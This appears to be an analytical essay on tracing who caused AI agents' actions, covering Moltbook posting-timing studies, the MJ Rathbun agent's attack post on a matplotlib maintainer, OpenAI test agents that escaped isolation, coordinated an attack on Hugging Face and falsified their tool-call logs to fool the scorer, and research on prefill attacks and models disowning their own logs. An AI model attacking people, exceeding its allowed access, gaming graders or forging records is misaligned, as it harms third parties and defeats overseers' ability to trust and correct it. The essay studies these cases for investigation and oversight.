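Someone who can see only an agent's public posts can study when it posts, but can't re-run it or put a decoy among its tools. In February 2026, Ning Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, used the timing of posts to sort thousands of accounts on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, into agents acting by themselves and agents that people were prompting. Other researchers have since interpreted similar timestamps in the opposite way.

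### A forum for agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, where accounts post in topic communities, comment and vote. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents typically take part. The owner runs an agent with OpenClaw, a free harness, and installs Moltbook's instructions. A timer called the heartbeat then wakes the agent at intervals. Each time, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server, reads the feed, and may comment or post.

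Moltbook had 44 posts on January 28 and about 7,400 on January 30, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). Agents debated their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity.

Doubts about who was posting arose almost at once. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and that its claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. The news site 404 Media reported that the same flaw let people post as any agent. People could also post through the site's programming interface without using the flaw, and *humans can post on moltbook*, an article on the forum LessWrong, estimates that people wrote two-thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts. GPTZero, which sells a detector of AI-written text, found that the feed was mostly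 AI-written but that a few human posts drew a disproportionate response. Both findings could be right, since popular posts are a small part of the feed.

### Measuring the gaps between posts

Li's method depends on the heartbeat, an agent's periodic check of Moltbook. Moltbook instructed agents to wait at least four hours between checks, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore took even gaps as a sign of autonomy and uneven gaps as a sign of human prompting.

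The coefficient of variation measures how uneven the gaps between posts are. It is the standard deviation of the gaps (the square root of their average squared difference from the mean) divided by the mean. If one agent's gaps are 4, 4, 4.2, 3.8 and 4 hours, the mean is 4, the standard deviation is 0.126 and the coefficient is 0.03. If another agent's gaps are 0.2, 9, 0.5, 14 and 1.3 hours, the mean is 5, the standard deviation is 5.55 and the coefficient is 1.11.

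Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Li counted only posts, because agents may reply to a mention at any time. Of 55,932 authors over two weeks, 9,838 had the required minimum of five posts. The method classified 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell between the two thresholds.

Li then traced six themes that had made headlines, looking up the first account to mention each one. Li also compared each theme's share of posts before and after a shutdown of the site at the start of February:

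| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Uneven | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Uneven | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Uneven | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Human |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook's own instructions |
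| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li counted a theme as human if the first account to post it had uneven timing or if the theme's share more than halved. Li concluded that none of the six themes had started with a clearly autonomous agent, and that the stories of emerging machine consciousness were mostly human performances.

Both criteria are weak. Li found the first account by searching for words such as "awareness" and "existence", but the first post to contain them may not be the one that spread. The label also describes an account's whole posting history rather than that specific post.

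The earliest consciousness post, on January 28, was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought a person probably wrote it. The post seems to have come from an account called Dominus, because Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, cites a Dominus post with a matching title. But Lewis also found that on the same night Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody types that fast, so software probably submitted at least some of what Dominus posted.

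A theme's share can also fall because other posts multiply. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, found that 62.8% of posts over two months were not conversation. They were mostly short commands in a fixed format that claim units of a cryptocurrency token. On February 9, such posts made up 96% of the day's 371,221 posts. Li's supposedly complete collection has only 226,938 posts for two weeks, so it must have missed most of that day's posts. Any token posts it included would have lowered every theme's share, even if agents wrote about each theme as much as before.

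### How a punctual agent gets an uneven record

Lewis argues that regular timing can settle whether an account is automated, but irregular timing cannot. An agent may wake early because somebody mentioned it, or late because its owner closed the laptop or ran out of paid usage. It may also wake on time and decide not to post. Some invented posting records show how much this matters:

| Posting record | Coefficient | Li's category |
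|---|---|---|
| An agent posts at every four-hourly check | 0 | Autonomous |
| An agent posts at a random half of its four-hourly checks | 0.71 | In between |
| An agent's laptop is off at night, so its gaps are 4, 4, 4 and 12 hours | 0.58 | In between |
| An agent has 20 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, when the site was down | 1.44 | Human-influenced |
| An agent has ten gaps of 4 hours, then 40 of half an hour | 1.17 | Human-influenced |
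| A person writes a post every evening, with gaps of 23, 25, 24 and 24 hours | 0.03 | Autonomous |

No person prompts any of the five agents. If an agent skips checks at random, the coefficient is the square root of the share it skips, so the agent counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its checks.

The fourth and fifth records resemble what happened on Moltbook. Li mentions removing gaps of less than a second, but not the gap that the shutdown caused. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that the interval between checks changed from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5, in the middle of the two weeks Li studied. Because of this change, an agent that followed both versions perfectly could look erratic.

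The labels also changed with the length of the observation. When Li extended the study from ten days to fourteen, some accounts that had looked regular turned out to be irregular, which lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points. New accounts raised it by 4.6 points. The drop is partly arithmetic. An account with five posts has only four gaps between them, and the coefficient of variation of four gaps can't exceed 2 however erratic they are, but that limit rises as the account posts more.

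### The shutdown as a test

Li also considered two other possible signs of human involvement, which were the content of the posts, such as promotional language or a report that a task was finished, and the kind of Twitter account that owned the agent. Neither was related to timing. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.04 for both, and chance could easily explain values that small. Li suggests that the three signals capture different aspects of human involvement, which is possible, but the result would look the same if timing had nothing to do with human involvement.

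Li therefore used the shutdown as a natural experiment, an event that affects two groups differently without a researcher arranging it. Li reports that Moltbook went offline for 44 hours after the security breach and that every agent needed new login credentials before it could post again. If the labels were meaningful, the two groups should have come back at different times.

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of which agents returned first after the shutdown. According to the abstract, introduction and discussion, human-influenced agents did, since 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had uneven timing, compared with 36.9% overall (the main results give the overall figure as 54.8%). But according to a passage in the results, timer-driven agents resumed before the human operators did because they needed no manual reconfiguration. The evidence given there is that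 the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% for February 3 to 6.

Both figures may be correct, since one covers six hours and the other several days, but the explanations contradict each other. If the site had reset every agent's credentials, a timer-driven agent could not have returned until its owner stepped in. The shutdown also could not test the method if either order of return would have confirmed it.

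Both figures may also result from how posting regularity is measured. If an account posted before the shutdown and again soon afterwards, the long gap between those posts can be enough to put it in the human-influenced group. A window of a few days that starts after the restart excludes this gap and gives accounts little time to become irregular.

The dates of the outage are uncertain. According to Li's methods section, the site was offline from 17:35 on January 31 to 13:25 on February 3, nearly 68 hours. A start on February 1, the date in the introduction, would give the 44-hour figure. Either way, the site should have had no activity on February 2. Yet Li counts 101 comments by four busy accounts on that day, Lewis quotes a post from it, and *MoltNet* (2026) lists several collections with records for it. Zerhoudi and colleagues also report a burst of growth around then. The outage may have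 been partial, or some of the dates may be wrong. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

### Missing labels

The most direct way to check the method would be to run it on posts whose origin is known. Li had no such posts and lists this as a limitation. In later work, Ayan writes that nobody can determine from the data whether an agent was autonomous, directed by a person or simply operated by one. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied 3,479 authors active that spring and could not verify that all of them were non-human.

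Researchers can get true labels by running their own agents. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran agents on Moltbook for a week, using a timer set to start a session every 20 minutes. That schedule allowed 504 sessions per agent, but each completed about 400. When a session ran into server or rate limits, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different pace. A person therefore started some of the sessions without choosing what the agent wrote. Researchers could estimate the false-positive rate of Li's measure by running it on agents like these and on agents that people prompt for every post.

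Researchers who counted bots on Twitter had the same trouble for years. Many of them used Botometer, which scored how automated an account looked. In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (2020), Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested it for three months on 4,134 accounts they knew to be bots or people. The scores were imprecise, especially for German accounts, and changed over time, so the same account could be classified as a bot one week and a person the next. They warned that studies were counting many people as bots and vice versa.

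In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as malicious social bots, and found no such bots among them. Most of the accounts clearly belonged to ordinary people. In 2023, Hays and colleagues showed that detectors trained on one public collection of Twitter bots did poorly on others, which suggests that the detectors had learned the quirks of the collection they were trained on.

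Li's estimate that 54.8% of accounts were human-influenced has the same weakness. The method would produce the same figure if no accounts were human-influenced but 54.8% of agents posted unevenly without prompting.

### Even timing as a sign of a script

Li treats regular timing as a mark of autonomy, although on websites it is a classic sign of a simple script. The interpretation differs because Li compares an agent on a timer with a person who prompts one, and leaves out programs that post stored text on a schedule. Such a program would score close to 0 and count as autonomous, even though no model chose anything.

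Li's method probably mistook a script for independent agents in one group of 156 similar posts about "CLAW Mint", 64% of them from accounts that Li classed as autonomous. CLAW is one of the tokens that agents most often claimed with the fixed-format commands Ayan describes. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found one operation that had posted an identical CLAW command 2,411 times under 136 names. This inference assumes that the posts in Li's group were these commands.

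The posting rates support the same conclusion. An agent that posts once at every four-hourly check makes six posts a day, but Li's autonomous accounts made a median of 11.3 a day. Many of them must have been following another schedule, perhaps the 30-minute one that began on February 5.

Li interprets mechanical timing in comments the traditional way, as a sign of automation. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of all comments collected up to February 5, and nearly all of them appeared on that day. On 877 posts, at least two of the four accounts commented, typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person controlled all four with a script.

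Such coordination is much better evidence than the rhythm of a single account, because independent agents would rarely comment on the same posts within seconds of each other. It shows shared control, but not whether a model wrote the comments. The comments were more varied than those from other accounts, which Li admits fits poorly with a single operator. Three of the four accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data, so those scores are doubtful evidence of what other agents liked. On another occasion, according to *When Agents Talk*, spammers published about 5,000 posts in one minute.

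### Opposite readings of the same pattern

Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same coefficient for the 100 busiest accounts that were still active in March, counting comments as well as posts. Ninety-nine were irregular, with a coefficient of 0.7 or more. Li would suspect that a person was behind such accounts, but Zerhoudi and colleagues saw strong evidence of automation, because the accounts acted in rapid bursts separated by long silences. More than a quarter of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second. One account had performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

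Uneven timing can therefore come from a person who prompts an agent now and then or from a program that sends its output in batches. The length of the shortest gaps between posts distinguishes these cases far better than the coefficient does, but Li's method discards gaps below a second.

Researchers have a similar disagreement about what the time of day of posts shows. Zhang and colleagues found that activity in the first nine days peaked during American and European business hours. Because agents don't sleep, the researchers inferred that people were running most of them interactively. Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, used a later version of the same archive, covering 78 days. They found that each hour of the day had between 3.45% and 5.34% of the posts, close to the 4.17% expected from an even spread, and took this as a sign of automation.

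The site may have changed between the two studies, since token commands flooded it in the second week. Either way, a daily cycle is weak evidence of prompting, because an agent on a home computer stops when its owner switches the machine off for the night, even if the owner never tells it what to write.

### Who decided what to post

A timer determines when a model runs, but what the model writes depends on its instructions and on what it reads, and a person can supply either. An owner could write "found a religion" in the agent's character file, and the agent would post sermons at regular intervals. *On Moltbook* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a passage from *MIT Technology Review* that makes this point about the whole site, describing even the bot-written posts as closer to puppetry than autonomy.

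The reverse also happens. An agent called S1nth wrote that its owner had told it to post and then gone back to scrolling on a phone. If that is true, a person caused the irregular timing but the agent planned the content itself, yet Li's method would count the post as evidence of human influence.

Moltbook's own instructions also influenced what agents posted. They suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, which is why Li didn't attribute the "my human" posts to individual owners. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents largely ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, but that changes to hard limits or the checklist often affected behavior quickly. After the site capped what newcomers could do, their average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Thousands of agents followed steps from one file on the site's server, and each wrote its own text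 for those steps.

An injected instruction would be just as hard to detect from the timing. Gautam and colleagues flagged 9,247 posts that matched known patterns of prompt injection. An agent that read one during a scheduled check and obeyed it would post right on time, and Li's method would count that post towards its autonomy. An investigator would need the agent's files, its owner's messages and the posts it had just read to find out what had prompted the post. Nobody has these for 55,932 accounts, but an investigator may be able to get them for a single agent such as MJ Rathbun.

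## Investigations of single incidents

Someone harmed by an agent wants to know where a particular action came from, and a detector's average accuracy doesn't show this. In 2026, investigators examined three incidents. The first left little more than public activity on a code-sharing site and an anonymous statement, the second left internal logs and reasoning traces, and the third left only what public websites happened to keep.

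### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the change, and the agent then published an 1,100-word post attacking him. Nobody knew who ran the agent, so Shambaugh began collecting evidence in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog.

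Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the agent a social experiment. The agent ran on OpenClaw. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and the operator had told it to blog often about its work.

In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations. The most likely, at 75%, was that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval. Shambaugh gave 20% to the operator ordering the attack or approving it as it happened, and 5% to a person posing as an agent. This is the main evidence:

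| Evidence | What it makes less likely | Would it differ if the operator had ordered the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at regular intervals for 59 hours, with the attack 8 hours in | A person doing everything by hand | No |
| Research and long posts produced faster than a person could manage | A person writing unaided | No |
| Dashes, bold text, headings and lists throughout the agent's posts | A person writing unaided | No |
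| Straight apostrophes in the agent's posts, curly ones in the operator's statement | The agent having written the statement | No |
| A personality file telling the agent not to back down | The attack being inexplicable without an order | Probably not |
| An apology from the agent, and no further attacks | An operator who wanted to cause trouble | Perhaps |
| The operator's denial | An order | Only if the operator is honest |

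### Fifty-nine hours and one short message

A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. The account was active from Tuesday evening to Friday morning without a long break, a period that included the code proposal, the attack and a later apology. A person would have needed to sleep, so this is good evidence that software was running the account.

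The agent's 59 hours of work are almost no evidence about whether the operator ordered the attack. The operator had told the agent to set its own timed reminders, which would keep it working day and night unsupervised. The operator could also message it privately at any time, and described most of those messages as five to ten words long. An order to retaliate would have taken a few seconds to type and left nothing on GitHub, and the agent would still have worked for the same 59 hours.

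The activity data is therefore about equally likely whether the agent attacked unprompted or the operator ordered the attack (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Shambaugh's odds favour an unprompted attack by 3.75 to 1, so that preference must come from something other than this data. When publishing the data, Shambaugh called it good evidence that the agent was running autonomously but left open whether the operator had directed the post.

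Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day. This didn't help, because the agent was often replying to other people and the plot seemed to reflect when American users were awake.

The speed and style of the posts likewise suggest only that a model chose the words, which is the first condition for the agent having planned its own actions. A model also chooses the words when somebody tells it whom to attack. Speed and style don't fully rule out a person posing as an agent either, since that person could have had a chatbot write the posts.

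The statement's curly apostrophes are a smaller clue. Word processors usually insert them, so the operator probably wrote the statement in one and pasted it into the agent's blog. The spelling mistakes and wandering style also suggest a human author. But because the statement appeared on that blog, it also shows that the operator could publish there by hand, which slightly supports the explanations that involve a person.

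### The personality file and the operator's word

The operator published SOUL.md, the file that sets the agent's character. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, push back when right, support free speech and not be an asshole. Shambaugh found the file surprisingly tame, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

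The file makes an unprompted attack more plausible, because an agent with these instructions might well treat a rejection as something to fight. But the operator could still have ordered the attack, since an operator who wanted a fight could have written the same file and then also sent a message telling the agent to attack.

It is also unclear who wrote the file. Some lines contain errors that look human, others read like a model's prose, and OpenClaw's standard version of the file invites the agent to edit it. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared, but said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. If a post there led the agent to add one of those lines, the attack would have originated partly with a stranger who had no authority over the agent. Shambaugh's 75% estimate covers both this possibility and a file written mostly by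 the operator, but only the second clearly fits the definition of own planning used here.

In the statement, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only to "act more professional". The operator also writes "I did tell it what to say", but given the surrounding denials, a missing "not" is by far the most likely explanation.

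Little of this has independent support. The agent published a copy of the personality file that matched the operator's except for several missing lines at the end, but the operator controlled both accounts. The agent also commented that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. In the same exchange, it seemed to say that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance, and Shambaugh advised against relying on it.

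The behaviour afterwards is somewhat better evidence. Someone trying to provoke people would probably have done it again, and an operator who was paying attention might have removed the attack once the agent had apologised. But the operator kept the agent running for six days and came forward only anonymously. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story spreading. If that was the operator, they would have had a motive, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists were more likely.

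The main objection to the 75% estimate is that no outsider saw the prompts. Shambaugh's only logs were of the agent's actions on GitHub. One of the blog's readers suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent, because the attack differed so much in tone from its other posts. The harness's log for the eight hours before the attack could probably show whether this happened, if the log was complete and unaltered. The AI companies could supply only fragments, because the operator had switched between models from several providers so that none of them could see all of the agent's activity.

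The odds are one well-informed person's judgement. They seem reasonable, but the evidence rules out little except a person doing everything by hand. Even the 5% depends partly on Li's estimate of human influence on Moltbook, which is too weak to rely on much.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without access to the open internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

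METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' shared board. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time.

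With these records, METR could answer the question that Shambaugh couldn't. It found that all or nearly all of the attacking agents had started with an ExploitGym task. Their instructions were to use one specific flaw, with a warning that other approaches would fail. The instructions didn't include attacking Hugging Face, although other agents later assigned some of them to help with the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

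### Why they attacked

Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible by accident. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. This is strong evidence that agents went to the board because their tasks were difficult, and it doesn't depend on the agents' accounts of their motives. Part of the effect may be that agents with hard tasks worked for longer and had more time to find the board.

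OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR thinks that most of them cared more about the scorer, the program that would mark their work.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, so they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, they looked for information about the scorer, which they hoped to find in Hugging Face's private data.

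METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
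| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model assigned each agent a single main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR warns that these two reasons were often hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's record to learn how the scorer had treated it. The investigators also didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. Many agents had no clear plan and joined hoping to find something interesting.

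The two reports therefore agree on the main point, that the agents wanted to pass a test by cheating, but METR's ranking of the motives is much less certain. An investigator with only Hugging Face's server logs would have seen agents copying private test data and probably assumed they wanted the answers. The reasoning traces are the only evidence that the scorer mattered more to them.

### Instructions from other agents

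The agents' messages included questions, discoveries and orders. One agent took charge of much of the early work and, while it was active, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this agent. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

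METR says the agents may have taken these requests as instructions. OpenAI lists three causes of the incident: the impossible tasks, the models' persistence, and messages that made other models deviate from their goals.

An order from another agent is close to an injected instruction as defined here, because the sender had no authority over the recipient. But nobody hid the order in other content, and the sender usually wanted the same thing as the recipient.

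The 90% of agents that joined may not have been obeying orders. Most were copies of one model with the same problem, so a message saying only that somebody had found a way into Hugging Face might have led most of them to make the same choice. To separate the effect of the commands from that of the discoveries, researchers could re-run the agents with the commands weakened and the discoveries left in the messages, as AttriGuard does with emails. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model.

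The reasoning of individual agents is more direct evidence. Some agents asked others to volunteer for risky experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task but give the group useful information. One volunteer wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It then tried to delay for two hours, until another agent pressed it to keep its promise. It appears to have given in, but METR didn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

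Messages could also lead agents not to act. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another refused, saying this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. A third read about the attack, judged it malicious and decided not to take part.

The agents couldn't always tell who was giving orders, because anyone on the board could post under any name. One agent impersonated another by mistake and set off an action it hadn't intended. After this, 19 agents began to sign messages with cryptographic keys, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

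OpenAI attributes the cooperation to training. It had taught its models to share work through an official tool, and it believes they extended this to improvised channels. When it reviewed one training run, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply over time. METR heard a similar explanation from one researcher but had no mandate to investigate it.

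In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and harness from its commercial coding product, and their tendency to break into infrastructure outside their task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This suggests that the operator's instructions matter a great deal, but the experiments didn't measure the effect of the other agents' messages.

### Gaps and forgeries in the record

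METR checked how complete its transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and searching for the agent that sent each one. It found the exact action behind 93 and the likely sender of six more. METR concluded that it had transcripts from nearly all the relevant agents, covering slightly over 90% of their activity on the board.

The investigators first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI estimated covered only around 30% of the activity. At the time, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, was a stage in a joint project. When they had a larger set of transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name.

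Part of the log of tool calls, which investigators normally treat as their most solid evidence, was false. To mislead the scorer, the agents developed ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could have missed subtler ones.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. This seems to conflict with METR's finding of false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The two may be describing different runs or different logs. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

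The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, since many were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

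OpenAI also set the dates the investigators could cover, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR and OpenAI agreed on the seven questions, one of which METR added at OpenAI's request. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

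### Working back to a task from public records

In September 2026, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI apologised the following week, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). A few days before the apology, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs.

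Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours studying this and related activity for the company Asymmetric Security, using only public data. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, they inferred that the agents' original task was to research public health and other data, possibly as part of an evaluation.

The first half of that inference is fairly strong. Archived requests show the agents looking for Australian health and prescription statistics, United Nations trade figures and data on American universities. In June, an account called ResearchHelperY asked on a public wiki for exact prescription figures for local areas in the state of Victoria. An attacker looking for secrets would have little reason to collect so many published statistics.

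The idea that this was an evaluation is more speculative, because ordinary research requests from customers often require one exact figure, just as test questions do. The public records don't contain the wording of the task, so they can't show whether the instructions limited how the agents could get the data. Because the wiki post asked for help, it could have influenced other agents that read it, as the message board did in July.

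Majid and colleagues point out that some records had disappeared or were inaccessible. Those records could include an early instruction that changed what the agents did.

### Access to evidence in the three cases

| Evidence | MJ Rathbun | Hugging Face | Australian sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' actions | Activity on GitHub and the blog | Most tool calls, some of them falsified | Whatever public websites had kept |
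| Original instructions | The operator's account of them | Known | Inferred from the agents' searches |
| Messages to the agents | None from before the attack, apart from the operator's recollections | Most messages from other agents | A few public posts |
| Reasoning traces | None | About 1,300 transcripts | None |
| Re-runs of the main model | None | None | None |

Investigators' access to logs mattered more than the amount of work they did. METR's investigators could read an agent's instructions and follow its reasoning up to the attack. With a similar log, Shambaugh could have searched the eight hours before the post for a message from the operator, and Majid and colleagues could have read the task instead of reconstructing it from searches.

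In July, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, as The Decoder reported. This would help more with agents that a company runs itself than with an agent like MJ Rathbun, whose anonymous operator kept the only complete record.

Even the Hugging Face investigation did not include a re-run of the main model. Anthropic revised its view of its own models' break-ins after a longer study that included such re-runs, and re-runs might also have changed METR's findings on motive. Those findings depend heavily on what the agents wrote while deciding what to do.

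## What the agent itself says about its actions

The simplest way to find out why an assistant forwarded a tax statement is to ask it. Some models can distinguish their own words from text that someone else inserted into their responses, though not reliably. This ability hardly helps with injected instructions, because an agent that follows one writes the tool call itself. The agent's account of its reasons is more relevant, but it can be wrong even when the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

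### Words put in a model's mouth

A prefill is text that someone inserts into the record as if the model had written it. Anyone who controls the harness can do this. A developer could, for example, insert a finished send_email call under the assistant's name, and the model would continue from a call it never made. Researchers use prefills to see how a model behaves once it has apparently started doing something harmful.

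Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether eight models notice text inserted into their own output. They used harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. For Claude Opus 4.5, that left 652 of 1,527 questions. They then inserted text favouring the option the model had rejected into its reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier reply.

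After the model had continued from this text, the researchers asked whether any of its earlier content had been inserted. The question explained what a prefill attack is, and the model had to answer "me" or "not me" at once, without reasoning. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Where the researchers inserted text | Inserted text flagged | Flagged when the text imitated the model's own answers |
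|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 0% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 0% |

Opus flagged none of its genuine text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught far more inserted text, including 89% of the reasoning and 66% of the openings, but it wrongly flagged 2.6% of its genuine openings and 4.0% of its genuine earlier replies. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest false-positive rate, flagging 7.9% of its own reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost nothing. More capable models released since then may do better.

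How well Opus detected inserted reasoning depended heavily on the wording of the question. It caught 95% of the inserted reasoning with the most effective wording, but did worse than in the table when the question didn't mention prefill attacks.

Style was a major clue for the Claude models. Opus itself wrote the inserted text in the table after being told to argue for the other option. The Claude models flagged such text much more often when a different model had rephrased it. Detection almost disappeared when the writer had five of the target model's genuine answers to imitate (last column). Someone trying to frame an agent could presumably imitate its old messages in the same way.

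### Agents judging their own logs

Wang and colleagues also tested records that look more like an agent's log. In one test, they showed models runs in which an agent had stolen data or sabotaged research, and presented each run as the model's own. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of them. But the researchers had no genuine examples of Opus doing such things, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown its own runs. Opus may disown bad behaviour whether or not it was responsible.

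Runs on ordinary software bugs did allow a comparison, because the researchers knew which model had produced each one. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly all of the runs, including most of its own successful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own, saying "I remember the whole thinking process." Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a run if it had succeeded. An operator who questions an agent after an accident is asking about a failure, so a denial from a model with this bias would be very weak evidence.

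Some correct answers also depended on formatting artifacts. The testing software had left hidden codes in some of GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as proof that it hadn't written the text. Removing the codes changed how often Opus 4.5 claimed authorship.

A more controlled test used 198 conversations in which the researchers replaced one of the assistant's replies with text from another source. Fourteen models read the same conversations and estimated the chance that the reply had been inserted. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, which is worse than guessing.

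### What the judgement rests on

A model could decide whether it wrote a word by rereading the conversation and working out what it would have said, or by checking a stored trace of what it had been about to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) looked for the second process in Anthropic's Claude models.

Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked afterwards whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding a pattern associated with bread to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) while it read the sentence. In the published example, Claude Opus 4.1 then said it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the word had come to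 mind.

Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Opus 4.1 called the forced word an accident significantly less often when the matching concept had been planted before it. The reduction was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and it remained when Lindsey compared it with the effect of planting an unrelated concept. Planting the matching concept after the forced word had no similar effect, so the model seems to check the word against something it computed before the word appeared.

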